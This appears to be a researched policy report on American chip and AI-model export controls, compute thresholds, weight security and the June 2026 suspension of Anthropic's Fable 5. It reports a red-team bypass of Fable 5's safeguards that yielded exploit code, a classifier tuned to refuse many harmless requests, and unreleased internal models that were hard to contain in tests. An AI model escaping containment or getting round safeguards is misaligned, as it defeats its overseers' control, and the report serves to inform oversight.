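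Nvidia also sent the chips through the United States so that the U.S. government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). But Beijing held back approval for large-scale imports, even though Chinese technology companies wanted the chips. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so Beijing's decision, rather than those rules, kept these chips from Chinese laboratories.

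Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on November 17 that the company had stopped shipping the approved chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

### The rule of November 19, 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could usually rent one abroad. The Bureau had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies rented heavily. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, cites a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200 chips from a Japanese cloud provider. It adds that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years.

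The new rule requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips when the seller or owner knows that a data centre will use them to give companies based in China more than 12 million TPP of computing power. The rule also applies to companies based in Macau and the other countries under an American arms embargo, and to subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is based in any of these places. The Bureau will judge applications case by case.

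In the summary of *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security discusses stopping Chinese companies from training advanced models. Later, it says it wants to prevent access to enough computing power for "training or running" them.

Morrison Foerster describes several details that decide how much the rule catches:

- The limit applies to a single data centre or to a group of linked ones, meaning sites on a network that share resources, balance their workloads and copy data as a unit.
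- A data centre that starts serving Chinese companies above the limit after it has bought its chips needs a licence too.
- Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, until February 17, 2027, or they "face future export restrictions".

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social network shows each user, because the Bureau considers them less of a threat to national security. The exemption could be hard to police, because the same chips can switch between recommender systems and language models within a day, and some Chinese companies, such as Alibaba, develop both. Switching to language models would count as a change of use, but the data centre's operator would have to notice it.

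The Bureau also added a licence requirement for all advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies based in the United States are exempt if they report their shipments. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter export rules. The same document makes it harder for companies from restricted countries to have advanced chips made abroad. It also formally repeals the unenforced January 2025 rule, including its control on model weights.

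In early November, Nvidia had already told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*.

### What 12 million TPP can train

A data centre would reach the limit of 12 million TPP with about 758 H100s, at about 15,800 TPP each, or 222 of the newer B300s, at 54,000 each. Tencent's 15,000 B200s come to about fifty times the limit, so a deal of that size now needs a licence.

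At full speed, 758 H100s could do about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of 16-bit arithmetic in a year, or twice as much in 8-bit. Real training runs are much slower because chips spend part of the time waiting for data. DeepSeek's figures for V3 imply about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on each chip, roughly a third of the 16-bit peak, even though DeepSeek did most of the multiplication in 8 bits. At that rate, the 758 chips would do about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year.

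| Training run | FLOP | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 5 months |
| A run at the EU's threshold, about the estimated size of Kimi K3's pre-training | 10²⁵ | 15 months |
| A run at California's and New York's threshold | 10²⁶ | 12 years |

The limit therefore rules out a 10²⁶ FLOP run at one site. It allows a model like V3, which was close to the frontier in December 2024, and will allow better models each year as algorithms improve. A laboratory would still struggle to compete with 758 chips, because experiments use far more computing power than the final run.

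### What 12 million TPP can run

Somala says that chips use about 10% of their arithmetic capacity when they generate tokens, compared with 30% to 50% in training. An H100 does 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so 10% is 99 trillion. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, at two operations each, so one chip could generate about 480 tokens a second. The 758-chip data centre could then generate about 31 billion tokens a day, or about 88 billion with a model of V3's size, which has 37 billion active parameters. These figures could easily be off by a factor of two or three, since the 10% varies with the length of the texts and the number of simultaneous users.

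Thirty-one billion tokens a day would be enough for 31 million ordinary answers of 1,000 tokens each, or for 10,000 long agent tasks if each takes 300 calls of 10,000 tokens. That much capacity could be very useful to an intelligence service looking for flaws in foreign power grids. Renting 222 B300s for a year would cost about $14 million at the late November price of $7.19 per chip-hour, which a government agency can easily afford.

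Small malicious groups are much further below the limit. The 64 H800s that could hold Kimi K3 total about 1 million TPP, a twelfth of what the rule allows without a licence. The rule therefore doesn't limit such groups' use of a copied model, and a threshold low enough to restrict these groups would also restrict ordinary businesses that rent a few dozen chips.

Serving a whole economy would take far more than 31 billion tokens a day. Spread over 1.4 billion people, that is 22 tokens each, about one sentence.

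Because the limit is in TPP, it also ignores differences in memory speed. An H200 has about the same TPP as an H100 but faster memory, so a data centre full of H200s could run more work under the same limit. Older chips also benefit, since the 758 H100s can read about 2,600 terabytes a second from memory, while 222 B300s can read about 1,800. A Chinese company that wants to run models would therefore often do better to rent old chips than new ones. Adding a limit on memory speed would remove this advantage.

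### Splitting the work between sites

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord expected that governments would find it harder to track frontier models by watching the largest data centres, because inference is easy to spread between sites.

The November rule has a similar weakness. A Chinese company could rent just under the limit from each of ten unrelated data centres. Unconnected sites don't count as linked, so none of them would need a licence. The company would have 7,580 H100s in total, enough to generate about 310 billion K3 tokens a day, because each site can run its own copy of the model and serve its own users. The chips would be much less useful for training, because without a network between them the sites could train ten small models but couldn't combine their work on one large model.

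Researchers are trying to reduce how much data such a network has to carry. In ordinary training, the chips combine their results after every step, over connections of 400 gigabits a second or more. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model for perhaps 20 steps. The sites then exchange heavily compressed records of their changes and average them. This can work over an ordinary household internet connection.

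*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates the cost of hiding a large training run by distributing it. The paper assumes a strict international agreement that requires owners to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. To avoid registration, the developer uses many sites of at most that size, each with a 100-megabit connection, and trains for up to two years.

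| Training run | Sites | Cost of hardware | Compute after losses in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The last column shows how much compute a normal data centre would need to train an equally good model. As the run grows, this becomes a smaller share of the compute the developer uses, mainly because small sites can't hold a large model, so the developer has to train a small one for too long. The copies of the model also drift apart between exchanges, and averaging many of them wastes some of the work. A developer who spends $3.8 billion on a 10²⁶ FLOP run gets a model that a normal data centre could train with about a fifth of the compute.

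Rahman concludes that distributed training can get around every existing or proposed compute threshold. The evidence for the smaller runs is fairly good. The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP and matched the quality of an older Meta model of similar size. For the larger runs, Rahman extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model to runs with thousands, and says the exact numbers above 10²⁶ FLOP are very uncertain. The paper also assumes that the developer has tens of trillions of words of good text and can keep the operation secret for up to two years.

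These results matter more for rules that depend on finding large clusters than for export controls. The 34 sites in the 10²⁵ FLOP example contain 544 chips in total, fewer than the November rule allows at one data centre, so a Chinese company would have no reason to spread them out. It would have a reason to spread out a 10²⁶ FLOP run. Six data centres just under the limit could do that much arithmetic in two years if splitting the work caused no loss of efficiency, and they would lose much less efficiency than thousands of tiny sites do. The six would probably count as linked because they would be sharing one job. But the rule depends on what the seller or owner knows, and if the data centres had different owners, each owner might see only an ordinary customer.

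Distributed training also needs more chips than ordinary training for the same result, about three times the spending at 10²⁵ FLOP. This is hardest on a country that is short of chips. Rahman therefore considers a register of who owns each chip one of the best countermeasures, along with rewards for whistleblowers and limits on both the memory and the processing power of unregistered hardware. Monitoring internet traffic would probably not work. The register and memory limits would also make it harder to run models in secret, since a model's weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that run it.

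### Where China gets its computing power

ChinaTalk's estimate adds up four sources, in units of the H100's 8-bit arithmetic.

| Source | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
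| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

The total is about an eighth of the world's stock of AI computing power. A companion article, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, estimated how much computing China's AI companies need and reached almost the same number. The agreement is reassuring, but the second estimate involves a lot of guessing, as its writer admits.

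**Smuggling.** Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100 equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This is higher than ChinaTalk's estimate, and it assumes that smugglers sent more of the newest chips. Public allegations account for almost 300,000, half of them from one case in which American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of chips. The main uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Trade figures also suggest a large flow through Malaysia. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

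Rented chips are the largest source and the hardest to count, because cloud companies don't publish their customers' names. According to a ChinaTalk article, delays over long distances make rented chips unsuitable for large-scale training. A reader of the article disagreed and argued that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are the bigger obstacle. Carnegie's report supports the reader about delays, since it found that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest models in Southeast Asia. If the reader is also right about user data, Chinese companies use foreign data centres mainly for research, training and foreign customers, and serve people in China from chips at home. The November rule would then do more to slow new models than to limit the use of existing ones within China.

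The line between renting and smuggling isn't always clear. According to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), White House science adviser Kratsios accused Moonshot in July 2026 of buying servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and using others in Thailand, probably for training. Buying the servers would have broken the existing export rules. It is less clear whether using the others in Thailand did, and Morrison Foerster calls some of the new rule's claims about earlier such arrangements contestable.

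**Chinese chips.** Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s and less than 4% of Nvidia's output. Its newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic speed of the H100, which came out in 2022. But one version, the 950DT, reads memory about as fast as an H100. At an assumed price of $20,000, it would offer as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300 at $40,000. For running models, Huawei's best chips are therefore much closer to Nvidia's than they are when measured by TPP.

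Huawei struggles to make enough AI chips because it can't get enough high-bandwidth memory, so half of its 2026 chips use a slower kind. Huawei designed those chips for the first stage of inference, in which the model reads the user's question. The model can process all the words at once, so this stage needs more arithmetic and less memory speed than writing the answer. Epoch AI expects that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The December 2024 controls on memory may therefore restrict how many models China can run on its own chips more than any limit on arithmetic does.

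At the same rough serving rate as before, all 2.8 million H100 equivalents running Kimi K3 would generate about 115 trillion tokens a day, or 82,000 for each person in China. That is enough for 80 ordinary answers per person every day, or for one long agent task per person every five weeks. The real capacity is smaller because many of these chips are used to train models or recommend videos, though the H20s' fast memory would raise it somewhat. Chip controls can therefore limit how much of China's economy runs on agents, but they can't keep China from giving its people a good chatbot.

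A company that builds a popular model may not own the chips, so it can run short of them sooner than these totals suggest, as Moonshot did in July.

### Early effects of the new rule

If the November rule cut off every rented chip, China would lose a little over a third of its estimated computing power. Huawei's 2026 output would nominally replace most of the loss, though with weaker chips and less mature software. The Chinese government could replace more than half of the loss within weeks by letting in the 600,000 H200s from Hong Kong. The rule may therefore push it to choose between China's AI companies, which want American chips now, and its chipmakers, which benefit from a protected market.

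The strongest signs of an effect so far are the forecasts in The Business Times that without overseas computing Moonshot would need a year or more between major releases, instead of six months, and that Z.ai's GLM-5.5 could be delayed further. Moonshot has reason to exaggerate, since it might hope for a licence or softer rules. Its forecast also assumes it would lose all access to overseas computing, whereas the rule allows rentals below the limit and leaves room for licences. But the forecast fits other evidence that losing data centres abroad does the most harm to research and training, which take large numbers of chips for months.

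The rental price of a B300 fell about 7%, from $7.72 per chip-hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. The fall is small and could have other causes, but it is what one would expect if some Chinese customers were leaving. Asian data centres were also asking American companies whether they would take over capacity that Chinese customers had been using, and Malaysia planned to warn its data centres about companies on American blacklists.

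If American companies do take over the capacity, the rule will widen their lead over their Chinese competitors, because they will gain the chips those competitors lose. Much depends on how many licences the Bureau grants to data centres that already have Chinese customers before the data centres' 90 days run out on February 17.

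## Whether weights and access can be controlled

The November 2026 rule on rented chips also removed the only American export control written for model weights. That control had existed for 22 months, and no company had to follow it. The chips needed to run a copied model fall far below the new rule's limit, so a lot depends on whether governments and developers can control the models themselves.

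### The export control on weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created an export control on model weights, under classification number 4E091. Companies needed a licence to send abroad the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The Bureau would normally refuse licences, except for 18 friendly countries such as Japan, Germany and Britain. Companies based in those countries or the United States could store weights in most of the world without a licence if they met security conditions. The control also covered closed models trained abroad on chips made with American technology.

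The Bureau argued that a single leak could do permanent damage, because a terrorist group that obtained the weights might keep the model's full abilities forever.

But the rule exempted all published weights. The Bureau knew of no open model trained with 10²⁶ operations, thought the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones, and judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. It cited the benefits to small research groups that study safety and small companies that build translation tools. The rule also put no new limits on customers who use a model through its developer's service.

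The threshold was too high to cover most later models. The table applies the rule to models for which Epoch AI has estimated training compute or the developer has disclosed a range.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Weights | Covered by 4E091? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Closed | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Closed | No |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | Under 10²⁶ | Closed | No |
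| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Open | No |

The Bureau also wanted to free closed models once an open model had overtaken them, because there would be no reason to steal the weaker one. The legal text exempted a closed model if its developer had used fewer operations than it takes to train a model as capable as the best open one. This test frees overtaken models only if good open models need a lot of compute. Kimi K2.5, an open model, scored one point higher than Grok 4 on Epoch AI's index with about an 86th of the compute, so Grok 4 would have stayed under control.

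Even with a lower threshold, 4E091 would have covered only cases where a company knowingly sends a model's weights abroad. A licence requirement doesn't stop theft, or distillation, which needs only the model's answers. The security conditions might still have helped prevent theft, since companies store copies of their weights in foreign data centres to serve customers there, and each copy is another target.

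Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, and its under secretary for export controls, Jeffrey Kessler, told officials not to enforce it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The classification stayed in the regulations until the new rule removed it on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

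### Protecting the file from theft

Keeping closed weights private therefore depends mostly on the developer's own security. The usual measure is the set of five security levels in a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, which defines each level by the attackers that a system at that level would probably be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
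| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by the most capable states | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Those states' top-priority operations | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

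Even a Level 4 operation would cost a state far less than training a frontier model. In 2024, RAND judged that companies could not yet reach Level 5 and would need help from national security agencies to do so.

Because weight files are large, one useful defence is to cap how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. A terabyte takes a little over two hours to copy at one gigabit a second, but about three months at one megabit a second, which gives security staff much more time to notice. Anthropic announced limits of this kind when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It designed that set of protections to stop criminals, corporate spies and most insiders, but not states that target the company specifically or insiders with unusually broad access, which puts the protections at roughly Level 3 at best.

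The 2025 revision of Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends a RAND security level for each dangerous capability. The company adds that one developer's security does much less good if others with equally capable models don't match it. Lisa Thiergart's warning about Level 5 applies to all of these developers.

The best-documented leaks of model weights came through people with authorized access. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA models, and within about a week someone had put the files on a public file-sharing network. Copies kept circulating despite Meta's takedown requests. In January 2024 Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked an older Mistral model.

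The known breaches at the largest companies involved documents and messages. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had read discussions on an internal OpenAI forum in 2023 but had not reached the systems where the company builds its models. Linwei Ding, the Google engineer whom Thiergart mentioned, was charged in March 2024 with stealing trade secrets while secretly working with companies in China. Public cases probably understate the problem, since a spy agency that succeeded would have reason to keep quiet.

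### Eighteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026 the American government tried to control a model by restricting who could use it. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work.

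At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story. Anthropic now needed a licence to export two of its models or give any "foreign person" anywhere access to them, and faced criminal and civil penalties for violations. The order covered foreign customers inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone and left its others running.

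Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specifics. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

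The immediate cause, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave weaker models the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write code demonstrating the same exploit.

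Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result. Kessler told a House committee in July that the government had acted on its own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When asked who had done the analysis, he cited CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Kessler also confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not given the order the formal review they would give a licence application.

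On June 18, four members of Congress, two from each party, had asked in a letter whether other public models with the same ability, including open-weight ones, remained unrestricted (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). If Anthropic's tests are right, such models did remain unrestricted. One of them, Kimi K2.7, comes from a series of open-weight models, and no letter to Anthropic could affect it.

The government eased the controls in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to approved American organisations that defend critical infrastructure. He reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained blocked (Fortune, 2026). On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, citing the Bureau's evaluation of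 "the diversion risks now presented" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned on July 1.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks both requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. It blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also causes more false alarms, because Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to refuse many requests that are probably harmless. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8 instead.

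The episode shows how much control a developer keeps over a service. One letter to Anthropic made a model unavailable worldwide within hours, and the company could change the safeguards and turn the model back on. The control was also crude, because Anthropic had to cut off Americans to be sure of excluding foreigners. Hospitals, banks and security teams lost access, as did any spies using the model.

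Graylin and Rosenwasser overstate the effect when they add that the order locked out most engineers at American laboratories, where up to 70% of technical staff are foreign-born. The rules don't count citizens and lawful residents as foreign, wherever they were born. Even so, a company that has to cut off some of its technical staff from its newest model will find it harder to fix the flaw that caused the alarm.

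### Whether access is an export

American export law was written for things that cross a border or pass into foreign hands. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using a model involves neither, because the customer sends a question and receives an answer but never sees the weights or the code. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in 2016 that having potential access to a technology does not amount to receiving it. It also treats ordinary compiled software more leniently than source code, although experts can, with much effort, reconstruct source code from compiled software.

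Commerce could argue, with some justification, that distillation makes access equivalent to a transfer, because a student model can learn a lot from its teacher's text alone. But distillation takes many answers. It might justify monitoring for unusually heavy use, but hardly a ban on a foreign customer asking a single question.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds two more problems with the order. It applied to foreigners from every country, but the legal provision on military intelligence names particular countries. Congress was also considering a bill to give the Bureau power over remote access, which suggests many lawmakers thought it lacked that power. An American customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, but the government withdrew the order a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

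The November rule on rented computing avoids this difficulty by attaching the licence to the chips in a data centre. A similar rule for models could attach the licence to weights stored in a data centre abroad, much as 4E091 did, but it would not affect a foreign customer who uses a model running in Virginia.

Commerce could still send another company a letter like the one in June. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce instead publish technical criteria in a temporary control category, so that developers know in advance which models worry the government.

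### Vetted users and internal models

Developers and the government have since relied more on releasing the strongest models in stages. An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary system in which a developer can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and agree with officials on which trusted partners get it early. On June 26 another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was giving its new models to a small group of such partners first. Mayer Brown doesn't name the company, but Graylin and Rosenwasser say the administration had also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

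It is unclear how voluntary this is. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the Bureau has "tools" it can use if they ignore the system. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that major policies increasingly reach individual companies through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone.

Staged release works because a developer can offer the same weights to two groups of users with different safeguards. A bank's security team can use Mythos 5 to find flaws in its own systems, while the public gets Fable 5. If a partner misuses the model, the developer can close its account. The benefit lasts until an open model catches up, as GLM-5.3 nearly did with Mythos Preview. It also depends on whether the partners include the people who maintain the vulnerable software.

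Such a system also needs a way to decide when a flaw in the safeguards is serious. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for rating bypasses by how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into a real attack, and how easy they are to find. Anthropic says the Amazon finding would score very low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same work. A government might reasonably want someone other than the developers to assign the scores.

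The most restrictive choice is not to release a model at all. Axios reported on November 24, 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and the unreleased models had been hard to contain in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some thought training should stop. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but added that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

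Ordinary customers cannot use an internal model, so they cannot distil it or try to get around its safeguards. Thieves and insiders can still reach it, and it is worth more to them because no open model is nearly as capable. The government may not learn of such a model through the voluntary system, because developers are asked to share models before public release and an internal model may never be released. Keeping models internal therefore makes weight security more important, and gives the government a reason to ask about models while companies are using them, not only at launch.

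### Once the weights are public

None of these measures works for a model whose weights the developer has published. If Anthropic had put Fable 5's weights online on June 9, people in many countries would have had copies by the time Lutnick's letter arrived three days later. Much of Fable 5's protection comes from the classifiers that run beside it on Anthropic's servers and from the request records Anthropic keeps for 30 days to look for misuse. Someone with a copy of the weights would run the model without either, and Anthropic could not add improved classifiers to that copy.

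A developer can delete the original download page or change the licence for later versions, as Meta could have done with LLaMA. Neither step removes the files from other people's disks or affects the models others have built from them.

A government also has little power over developers in other countries. The 4E091 control was meant to cover foreign models on the basis of the American technology in the chips that trained them, but it applied only to closed models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after Lutnick's letter, and Graylin and Rosenwasser report that others followed. Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own open model a day later, built on Alibaba's Qwen. Sakana, a leading Japanese laboratory, advertised a model as free of the risk of export controls. Z.ai and Sakana clearly expected independence from Washington to attract customers.

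Only Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights. It requires a filing and security assessment, which more than 700 models had completed by the end of 2025, but Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba have still published their weights worldwide.

American lawmakers have turned their attention to the companies that use these models. On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China announced a joint report under the headline *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*. The Republican chairmen compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to pay billions of dollars to replace it.

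IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that investigators found Chinese models already in wide use. Airbnb uses customised versions of Qwen to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that cost at least $5,000 each to run. Both companies said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing. Airbnb runs its Qwen models on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that this greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China.

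These details weaken the comparison with Huawei. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months, whereas replacing Huawei's network equipment took years. A downloaded model also keeps working if its maker goes out of business or Beijing orders the company to stop serving Americans. The stronger worry is that a model may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss, such as writing insecure code in certain situations. The committees warn that this risk grows as models become more capable.

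The report's recommendations fall under five headings:

- build an American alternative;
- find out which models companies and agencies are running;
- share information about threats and strengthen defences;
- impose costs on those who illicitly extract capabilities from American models;
- set durable rules and work with allies.

The committees also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). It will be difficult to find out which models companies run, because a free download leaves no purchase record and a company may not know which model a supplier has built into its software. The government can at least require federal contractors to declare the models they use.

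A ban of this kind would protect the government's own systems from a flawed or hostile model, but it would not stop a criminal from downloading GLM-5.3 to attack those systems. The call for American open models could make that problem slightly worse, since nobody could recall those models either. Washington could, however, require American developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before they publish it, a power it lacks over Z.ai.
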